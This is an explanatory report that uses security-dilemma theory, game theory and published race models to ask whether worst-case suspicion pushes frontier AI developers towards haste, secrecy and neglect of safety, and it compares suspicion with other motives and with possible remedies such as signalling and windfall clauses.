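# Does worst-case suspicion push frontier AI developers towards speed and secrecy at the expense of safety?

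## The claim and where it comes from

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, while the governments of the United States and China compete to lead in the technology. Many people who work on these systems think the systems could do enormous harm, either through misuse or because their makers lose control of them. Reducing that danger takes time and money, so a developer that tries to may fall behind.

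One explanation for haste among frontier AI developers is worst-case suspicion, which means planning as if a rival will do the most harmful thing it could do, however likely that is. The argument is that developers who plan this way will rush, conceal their progress and spend less on safety, even if every one of them would prefer a slower and safer course. The remedy depends on whether this is right. Better information about rivals could slow the rush with little loss to anyone if suspicion is the cause, but it might change nothing if developers rush because the rewards for being first are so large.

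### The chain of steps

The argument has four steps, and any of them could fail.

1. A developer cannot verify what a rival intends or what it has built. Public releases show only part of a rival's work, because companies also keep internal models, which they have trained and use but have not released. What developers disclose, and how fast news of their progress leaks, bears on how blind they really are.
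2. Unable to check, the developer plans for the worst. Experiments can test this by giving players a rival whose intentions they do not know and recording whether they choose as if it were hostile.
3. It therefore speeds up, hides its work and trims its safety effort. Game theory can show when each of these responses pays. Companies' release dates, testing periods and disclosures show what they have actually done.
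4. The rival sees this and does the same. The evidence here comes from earlier arms races, from relations between the United States and China, and from how companies reacted to the calls for a slowdown in 2026.

Secrecy makes imitation harder, because rivals can't react to work they don't see, and outsiders can rarely tell when a developer has quietly dropped a safety test. The loop therefore depends on visible signs, such as a burst of releases, new data centres, or silence from a company that used to publish. A suspicious rival may well find the silence the most alarming of these.

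In this report, speed is the rate at which a developer raises the capability of its best model, released or not. It also covers how quickly a model goes from the end of training to first use, since a company can hurry by cutting its tests short as well as by training faster. Secrecy means withholding facts that outsiders would need to judge how capable a developer's systems are, what it uses them for and how safe they are. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft does not count as secrecy if the company tells others what the model can do.

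Safety effort is the staff and computing power that a developer commits, and the delay it accepts, to find and reduce the dangers of its own systems. It covers testing before use, monitoring afterwards, research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and decisions to hold a model back. Effort matters relative to the danger, so a safety team that doubles in size may still fall behind if the models become far more capable in the meantime. The alternative is pacing, which means holding capability growth to a speed that safety work can match.

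There are reasons to expect speed, secrecy and neglect of safety to occur together, although a developer could work fast and publish everything, or run a secret project with a large safety budget. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race shortens the time for safety research and draws resources away from it. They also expect racing to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. These arguments are mostly about incentives between states, and they leave open how large the effects are.

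### The security dilemma

The chain is a new version of an old idea in the study of international politics. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) described groups that live side by side with no authority over them. Each worries about attack and gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and have to "prepare for the worst" by gathering power too, so no group ever has enough.

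The British historian Herbert Butterfield wrote about the same predicament in 1951, with more emphasis on psychology. As Booth and Wheeler (2008) describe it in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Butterfield argued that leaders who know their own motives are peaceful cannot enter into the fear they arouse in others. Booth and Wheeler divide the problem into a dilemma of interpretation, in which leaders judge whether the other side is arming to defend itself or to attack, and a dilemma of response, in which they choose whether to deter or reassure it. If leaders wrongly conclude that the other side plans to attack and respond with threats, they can create hostility that neither side wanted, which Booth and Wheeler call a security paradox. Worst-case suspicion amounts to settling the dilemma of interpretation by rule, without waiting for evidence.

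The most influential treatment is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis argues that the dilemma arises because many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. People can put bars on their windows at home without alarming anyone except burglars, but a British navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping was also large enough to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended. Leaders who miss this make things worse, because they assume the other side knows they are peaceful and so take its objections as proof of aggression. Jervis quoted an exchange from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation complaining about the treaty was showing a guilty conscience.

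Suspicion can feed on itself even when everyone wants the same thing. Jervis noted that when one person voices doubts about the others, the others have more reason to fear that this person will let them down, and so more reason to let that person down first. But assuming the worst is sometimes correct, and Jervis also saw a danger in too little suspicion. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to repeat the mistakes of 1914, treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the status quo, with disastrous results.

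Herz and Jervis wrote about states with no government above them. Two American AI companies do have one, and it could impose a common safety rule on both. Rendall and colleagues make the related point that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is harder across borders. Herz and Jervis's argument therefore fits the United States and China best, and it fits companies only to the extent that no one enforces limits on them.

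### When the dilemma is worst

Jervis argued that the security dilemma varies in strength, and that two conditions make it worse. The first is that attack has the advantage over defence. This can mean that offsetting a dollar of attacking forces takes more than a dollar of defence, which drives arms races, or that striking first is better than waiting, which turns crises into wars. The second is that offensive and defensive measures look alike, so a peaceful state cannot arm itself without resembling an aggressor. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives four possible worlds.

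| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Measures look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but states can often find compatible policies |
| Observers can tell measures apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

Beliefs about these conditions can matter as much as the facts. Before the First World War, most European decision-makers thought a quick offensive would win, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. In Jervis's view, Europe could have been in the safest of the four worlds if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

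AI research may meet both conditions. It could favour attack if a small lead can become a decisive one. AI systems already help to build their successors, and if each generation sped up work on the next, the leader might pull away very quickly. Rendall and colleagues list fears that the leader could then develop new biological weapons, find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also note that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if the leader had a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, and that others expect espionage to wipe out any lead.

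*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and it would have to undermine an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether either would happen, but as in 1914, believing in a decisive advantage may be enough to make people hurry.

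The case that offensive and defensive work look alike is stronger. AI that finds software weaknesses can help repair or exploit them. Outsiders can count planes and missiles, but as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI is hard to count and measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Even work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better tool for an aggressor.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which would help inspectors check that a country had none. That may be true of a dedicated state project, but it is less obviously true of companies that sell their most capable models to the public. Even if inspectors found such a project, they would still not know whether its owners had built it to attack or to protect themselves.

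In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) disputes that the dilemma varies in this way, concluding that great powers always face it and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, shifting AI research towards defensive uses would do little to calm relations between Washington and Beijing.

### What a rival might do and what it will probably do

Much of this disagreement depends on how states judge danger. Brooks's *Dueling Realisms* (1997) divides realists, who explain world politics mainly through power and security, into two camps. Neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer assume that states respond to the mere possibility of conflict, while those Brooks calls postclassical realists assume that states weigh its probability.

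Brooks found three reasons in neorealist writing for planning around the worst case. War can destroy a state entirely. Nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, which may change anyway. And a state's own preparations are the only real assurance it has. The political scientist Barry Posen, quoted by Booth and Wheeler, concluded that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". All three reasons have obvious counterparts in AI, at least for someone who believes that a rival's lead could be permanent.

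Brooks replied that none of this forces a rational state to ignore probabilities. Defence is expensive, and where attack is unlikely, a sensible government may accept some risk to build up its economy. Neorealists simply assume that it will not, and Brooks thought their theory's explanations depended mainly on this assumption rather than on the absence of a world government.

Suppose, for illustration, that rushing does a developer 20 units of harm whatever its rival is like, because of the extra risk of accidents. Going slowly does no harm if the rival is benign and 100 units if the rival is hostile. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is hostile. A developer that weighs probabilities expects 100*p* units of harm from going slowly, so it rushes only if *p* is above one in five. A developer that follows maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, compares 100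 with 20 and rushes even if *p* is one in a thousand. Brooks suggested that neorealist states behave this way (he called the rule "minimax", since it minimises the greatest possible loss).

The result reverses if the developer applies the same rule to its own systems. Suppose rushing could also end in a loss of control, valued at −500. Going slowly then has the better worst case, so it is the maximin choice. Katzke and Futerman make a version of this argument against advocates of racing. They argue that a technology powerful enough to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Worst-case suspicion therefore leads developers to rush only when they are more pessimistic about their rivals than about their own systems.

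The distinction also affects which remedies work. Better evidence that a rival is benign will change the behaviour of a developer that weighs probabilities, but a strict worst-case planner will respond only if the evidence rules out the worst case, which inspection cannot do. Jervis conceded that even perfect inspection could not guarantee a rival's future intentions, but thought it could calm present fears and give warning of trouble.

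Real people may fall somewhere in between. Brooks also considered prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people exaggerate rare but vivid dangers and will give up far more to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to zero than from 20 per cent to 10. Such people do consider probabilities, but from the outside they can look very much like worst-case planners. Haste alone is also weak evidence of worst-case reasoning, because in the example above a developer that puts the chance of a hostile rival at 40 per cent will rush even without such reasoning.

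### Three motives for haste

Developers have other reasons to hurry besides suspicion, and people who talk of an "AI race" tend not to separate them. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He could have been expressing fear of China, a desire for the rewards of winning, or a belief that America would use the technology better.

The suspicion argument depends on fear of what a rival would do with a lead. Jervis thought fear of exploitation drove the security dilemma more than anything else, and pointed to the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had a large enough safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought one would make catastrophe "all but certain". They disagreed about how much damage a lead could do, and people can disagree about that even if they distrust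 a rival equally.

Developers can want the first-mover prize, the extra profit or power that goes to whoever reaches a capability first, without suspecting their rivals. Even a well-intentioned rival will take customers if it gets there first. For much the same reason, Jervis treated the gains from exploiting others separately from the fear of being exploited. The balance between the two determines whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by rushing whatever the other does, or a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other shows it.

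The belief that one would develop AI more safely than one's rivals is harder to classify. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of that lead for extra safety work at the critical moment. In his argument, speed is a way to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that a government with such a lead would choose to use it for safety, though the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

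These motives lead to different behaviour. Suppose a rival proved itself entirely trustworthy and careful but kept working at full speed. A developer moved by fear could relax, and so could one that had trusted only itself with the technology. A developer moved by the prize would have as much reason to hurry as before. Or suppose a developer gained a comfortable lead. If it had raced for the sake of safety, it should slow down and spend some of that lead on testing and research.

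Developers' statements about their motives are weaker evidence than their actions in such cases, because developers who want profit can publicly cite fear of a rival as a respectable reason. Rendall and colleagues cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had built and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Some of the people involved probably believe what they say, and Rendall and colleagues warn that if the story becomes widely accepted, China may feel compelled to race, whether or not it was racing before.

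## Suspicion in the simplest games

Whether suspicion leads a developer to rush depends on what it could gain or lose as well as what it believes about its rival. The smallest game that separates these two factors has two developers, each choosing once, without seeing the other's choice, to be careful or to rush. A developer's payoff is *a* if both are careful, *s* if it is careful while its rival rushes, *t* if it rushes while its rival is careful, and *b* if both rush. Higher payoffs are better, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

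| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | *a* = 10 | *s* = 0 |
| **Developer rushes** | *t* = 8 | *b* = 3 |

Suppose first that *t* were 12 instead of 8. Rushing would then have the higher payoff against both a careful rival (12 against 10) and a rushing one (3 against 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and suspicion makes no difference in it, because a developer would rush whether it trusted its rival completely or thought the worst of it. The same holds whenever *t* exceeds *a* and *b* exceeds *s*. Learning more about the rival would not change this choice, but changing the payoffs, for example with a heavy fine for rushing, could.

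With *t* at 8, the game is a trust dilemma. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is careful. Care then pays *qa* + (1 − *q*)*s* on average, and rushing pays *qt* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Care is at least as good when

*q* ≥ (*b* − *s*) / ((*a* − *t*) + (*b* − *s*)).

A developer loses *b* − *s* by being careful when its rival rushes, and *a* − *t* by rushing when its rival is careful. In the table these are 3 and 2, so the cut-off is 3/5, or 60 per cent. A developer that is 70 per cent confident that its rival will be careful expects 7 from being careful and 6.5 from rushing, so it is careful. At 50 per cent it expects 5 and 5.5, so it rushes, even though its best outcome is for both to be careful. Both being careful and both rushing are equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone.

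More suspicion can also make a developer more cautious. If it were so dangerous for both developers to rush that *b* fell below *s*, a developer that expected its rival to rush would do better to hold back. If *t* also exceeded *a*, the game would be chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants to swerve only if the other won't. The suspicion argument holds only if *b* exceeds *s* and *a* exceeds *t*.

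### Maximin and its mirror image

A developer that follows maximin does not estimate *q*. The worst result of care is 0 and the worst result of rushing is 3, so it rushes. It rushes even if the rival is 99 per cent likely to be careful, when care would bring 9.9 on average and rushing 7.95. Two such developers get 3 each, and each can point to the other's rushing as proof that it was right to worry.

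Raising *q* won't change what this kind of developer chooses, but raising *s* might. If falling behind were worth 4 instead of 0, perhaps because the leader could do little harm with its lead, care would have the better worst case, and a developer following the same rule would choose it.

The table also leaves out accidents. If a rushed system might escape its maker's control, and only that maker would lose 100, maximin favours care instead, as in the earlier example. But losing control of a very powerful system would probably hurt everyone, so Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat it as a public harm. A careful developer can then suffer the −100 too, if its rival rushes. Both choices now have the same worst case, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Comparing the next-worst outcomes would break the tie, but it brings back the comparison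 of 0 with 3, which favours rushing however much rushing adds to the danger.

Assigning probabilities can settle choices that maximin leaves open. Suppose each developer that rushes adds an independent 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to both. Including this risk in the four payoffs lowers the cut-off from 60 per cent to about 39 per cent. If each rush adds a 5 per cent chance, taking care has the higher expected payoff whatever the rival does.

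Anyone who defends a rush by pointing to the worst case therefore needs a reason to fear a rival's victory more than an accident. Katzke and Futerman consider a state that counts human extinction and being at an adversary's mercy as equally bad. In their example, the United States is on the verge of building a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, and would count that as a total loss whether or not China kept control. It goes ahead because the first probability is lower, whereas maximin would rank the two options equally because their worst outcomes are equally bad.

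Another way to resolve the dilemma is to judge one disaster worse than the other. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. This ranking favours restraint if restraint removes the risk, but it gives less guidance if a rival might take the same risk anyway.

### How small doubts unravel restraint

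Even if two developers both want restraint and each knows that the other does, they might still rush because each is unsure whether the other doubts its intentions. The economist Thomas Schelling took up this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks he is about to shoot, and so on.

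One of Schelling's models is more reassuring than the story. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. The payoffs are 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for being attacked by surprise, so a side does better to attack only if the other's chance of attacking is above 50 per cent. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both stay at peace apart from those irrational attacks. If the chance is 80 per cent for one side, both attack. Fear does not build up by degrees in this model, because the original danger either justifies attacking or does not. Fear does spiral in some of his other models. In one, each man's nervousness raises the chance that he will fire, which makes the other more nervous. In another, the risk of a false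 alarm from an imperfect warning system makes each side more likely to attack.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that calculating players can also end up in an arms race because they do not know each other's preferences. In their model, two countries each decide whether to arm. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*, and a country that arms alone gains *µ*. Each country also has its own cost of arming, which only it knows. A country whose cost is below *µ* will arm whatever the other does.

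Suppose *d* = 10, *µ* = 0.5, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 9.

1. About 6 per cent of possible opponents have costs below 0.5, so they will certainly arm.
2. A country with a cost of 1 would rather hold back, but only if it is about 95 per cent sure that its opponent will too. It can be only 94 per cent sure, so it arms. Once it and others like it do so, the share that arms is 11 per cent.
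3. That is enough to tip countries with costs up to about 1.6, which brings the share to 18 per cent. The next step brings it to 24 per cent.
4. By the thirteenth step everyone arms, although 94 per cent of possible countries would have preferred that nobody did.

Each country can work through all the steps before it acts, so none of this takes time. Everyone still arms however few countries are aggressive, as long as *µ* is above zero.

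The process needs the right spread of preferences. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" is that for every cost *c*, the share of countries with costs of *c* or less, multiplied by *d*, is at least *c*. This means that each time some countries tip, there must be enough others with slightly higher costs. If the same 6 per cent remain but everyone else's cost is at least 2, the process stops at the first step, because a 6 per cent risk tips only countries with costs up to about 1. Restraint among AI developers could thus survive one or two known zealots if everyone else were much more cautious, but a smooth range from the reckless to the timid would be more dangerous.

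The unravelling also requires each side to doubt the other. If everyone knew one side's preferences, and that side was not eager to arm, the process could not take hold. A developer that made its preferences clear might therefore reassure a rival that kept its own hidden, which is more hopeful than the usual assumption that both must open up together.

### What talk and costly signals can repair

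Talk can reduce the risk of a race even though every developer wants its rival to be careful and so has a reason to promise care, whatever it intends. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which free, unenforceable messages cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost nothing, as long as countries that always want to arm are rare enough.

Messages can prevent an arms race because of how the countries in the middle use them. Peaceful countries send a friendly message and mean it. The most aggressive also send one, but then arm. Fairly tough countries, which mostly want to match the other side, send a hostile message. Two hostile messages lead to restraint, because they show that neither side is among the most aggressive. If one message is friendly and the other hostile, both countries arm. Two friendly messages usually lead to restraint, because fairly tough countries don't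 send them, and the resulting gap between the peaceful and the most aggressive stops the unravelling. A peaceful country will occasionally trust a liar and suffer for it. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler's 1935 naval accord with Britain as an insincere friendly message. Messages don't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side arms whatever it hears.

Actions can be more convincing than words if a hostile player would lose more by taking them than a friendly one would. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will. Kydd's later version of the model has two rounds, so that players can build trust in the first and use it in the second. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested that version in a laboratory experiment.

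In the second round of Yoder and Haynes's game, a benign player earns $1 if both players cooperate, 67 cents for exploiting its partner, 33 cents if neither cooperates, and nothing if its partner exploits it. A hostile player's payoffs are the same, except that it earns $1 for exploiting its partner and 67 cents if both cooperate. Suppose each player has a one-in-three chance of being benign, and benign players will trust anyone who cooperated in the first round. Winning that trust is worth 22 cents on average to either type. If the stakes are the same in both rounds, cooperating in the first costs a benign player about 11 cents on average and a hostile player about 33. Only benign players gain overall by cooperating, so cooperation shows that a player is benign. Hostile players will cooperate too if the first-round stakes are less than two-thirds of the second-round stakes, and even benign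 players won't if they are more than twice the second-round stakes.

For AI developers, a pledge that can be broken without consequence is probably too weak a signal, and stopping all training for a year may be too great a risk for an honest developer to take. Delaying a profitable release, or letting a rival's inspectors see a data centre, might fall in between. But the theory implies only that a suitable signal exists, and Yoder and Haynes found that people make poor use of it. Their 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, cooperated most after first rounds with middling stakes. Yet when initial trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even after a first round with those stakes.

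*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* points out that reliably repaying cooperation makes it less informative, because hostile players then have a strong reason to cooperate for show.

If words and signals are not enough, the players can try to change the payoffs. Schelling showed that a country can be safer if it gives up some of its ability to launch a surprise attack, because its rival then has less reason to strike first. He compared this to two wary business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and said that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

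### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman argue that it is, at least between the United States and China. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, but say the state would have to avoid three dangers to benefit from it.

The first danger is war. A nuclear power that believed its deterrent would soon be useless might attack the project's data centres and chip factories before the project finished. Secrecy offers little protection, because the project loses its lead if spies can penetrate it and is more likely to be attacked if they can't. The second danger is loss of control, which becomes more likely if progress is fast enough to produce a decisive advantage. The third is that the few people in charge of the system could use it to seize power at home. If these dangers are serious, racing alone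 is worse than mutual restraint, so *t* is below *a*, and each side will race only if it expects the other to.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both sides show restraint and 1 each if both race. If only one side races, one side gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which would make restraint the best choice in every case, but their text makes sense only if the 2 goes to the racer. With the 2 going to the racer, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side is also restrained is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. They conclude that treaty inspections could be "far from perfect" and still work.

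That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. Katzke and Futerman say the cut-off falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, but the formula doesn't include that gap. If racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 2, mutual restraint would still beat a mutual race by 10 to 1, yet the cut-off would be 91 per cent. Their own example of the 10 and 20 per cent risks is nearly as demanding, because there the United States should hold back only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that China will. They therefore need to show not only that a race would be terrible for everyone, but also that a state that raced alone would do badly, even though it would have more time for safety work than a state with a close rival. The threat of attack and the danger of a coup matter so much to their argument because a state racing alone would still face both.

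The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would still want to rush after its rivals had slowed down, and people who use the term often leave this condition out. A 2026 Axios article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, applied the term because AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, while anyone who slowed alone would risk defeat. Both statements are also true of a trust dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even from a selfish point of view.

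*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes the comparison explicit with a model of two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy and the military. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and rushing raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, from 50 to 80 against a careful rival or from 20 to 50 against a rushing one. Before counting the extra danger, rushing then raises that country's expected payoff by 2.4 in either case. But if either country rushes, the danger lowers the payoff for both.

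If that cost is 2, rushing is always the better choice and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 4, the game is a trust dilemma with a cut-off of 2.4/4, or 60 per cent. At 8, the cut-off is 30 per cent. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. Their assumption that a second country's rush adds no further danger favours rushing, because a country that expects its rival to rush then has no safety reason to hold back.

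They also consider a version in which the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Even with a shared cost of 2, both can hold back if careful work earns slightly more than rushing in the meantime. If the difference is 0.1 a round, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 20 per cent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. For a company whose fastest releases bring in the most customers, the ordinary returns may also favour rushing.

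Roussel and colleagues find both games, and others, within a single model. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and compare the harm from losing control with the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, racing is the only equilibrium under their formulas if that harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each state holds back whatever the other does. The outcome depends on trust only between these two thresholds. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so restraint becomes possible at a lower level of harm when states have less to gain by winning.

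When one state is well ahead, the leader may hold back while the laggard rushes to overtake it. The laggard would rush even if it could see that the leader had stopped, so it isn't acting out of fear that the leader will rush.

In all these models, the players form their estimate of their rival before the game begins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, a developer that rushes because it thinks its rival has only a 50 per cent chance of being careful may lower that chance further by rushing.

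## Race models: the prize for winning and the fear of a rival's victory

The simplest games give each developer two choices and fix the payoffs in advance. In race models, developers decide how much safety to give up, and the payoffs depend on who wins and whether the winner's system is safe. Researchers can therefore use them to compare how both the prize for winning and the fear of what a rival would do if it won lead developers to cut corners.

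### Racing to the precipice

In the founding model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

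In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. They call *e* enmity; at 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is less odd than it sounds, because a developer may know exactly what staff and computers it has without knowing how hard the problem is. If there are *n* teams and one of them lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, three things matter:

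1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, which is *es*.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average.

Teams stop cutting safety when a further cut would hurt them as much as it helps. This happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if teams choose complete safety. It rises with enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*), and falls as *µ* rises, because corner-cutting then matters less compared with skill.

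The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *µ* set to 1, which means that a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would from the largest possible lead in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
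| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised the modellers. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could overtake it with a level just under 0.5. That would give the runner-up an expected payoff of just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 from losing. The leader is secure only at 0.6 or below, where the runner-up would get no more than 0.3 from overtaking and would do at least as well by losing. At full enmity, the leader is secure only at 0.3 or below. A close race is therefore very dangerous, and teams that can see each other's capabilities know when the race is close.

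Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. If skill matters a great deal, it is unlikely that every team is weak, so private information can be safer than public information. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* at 2, the risk is 33 per cent if capabilities are private and 42 per cent if they are public. When capabilities are private, adding teams can also lower the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five cuts it from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

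These results about information depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. It finds that public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. With public information, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the added danger from states that discover they are close.

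### What enmity measures

Suspicion of a rival's intentions enters the model through enmity, the loss a team expects if its rival succeeds. Suppose a team would lose 0.3 in profit and influence if a benign rival succeeded, and 1 if a hostile rival did. A team that sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is hostile has an enmity of 0.37. In a two-team race with *µ* at 1 and no information about capabilities, two such teams choose complete safety. If both instead assume that their rival is hostile, they behave as if enmity were 1 and accept a 50 per cent risk of disaster, even though neither the technology nor the actual hostility of their rivals has changed.

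So the suspicion argument works in this model, but only if the suspicion is mutual, because every team has the same enmity and knows it. But a team can have high enmity without suspicion, because Emery-Xu and colleagues define enmity as "the opportunity cost of losing the race", which covers both the lost prize and the harm a rival might do. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second might have an enmity of 0.9 towards a rival it trusts completely.

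The prize for winning and the fear of a rival's victory call for different remedies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Two teams with an enmity of 0.9 face a 44 per cent risk of disaster if neither knows its own or the other's capabilities. If each pledges half the prize to causes it values almost as much as its own profits (in the model, it regards the donation as 20 per cent as bad as a disaster), their effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk falls to zero. This assumes, however, that the prize can be divided like money. A pledge to share profits would do little to calm a government that expects its rival to use AI to disarm it.

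Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology and merging projects. Merging would address both parts of enmity, since the partners would share the prize and could watch each other. It would also reduce the number of teams.

A developer may also worry that a well-meaning rival will be careless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, winning with a safety level of *s* instead of losing to a rival with a level of *r* is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*r*, where *e* is enmity. Even at zero enmity, a team gains by beating its rival if it is the more careful of the two. A developer that races only to keep AI out of careless hands therefore has no reason to cut its own safety to its rival's level.

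Enmity also affects how a developer behaves when it is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of technology races between states, a moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, but a very hostile one that is close behind the leader cuts corners and gambles. More capability can then make the laggard safer, because it no longer needs to gamble.

### Racing at an expected loss

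Companies may race even if they expect the race to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

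Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also hurt firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

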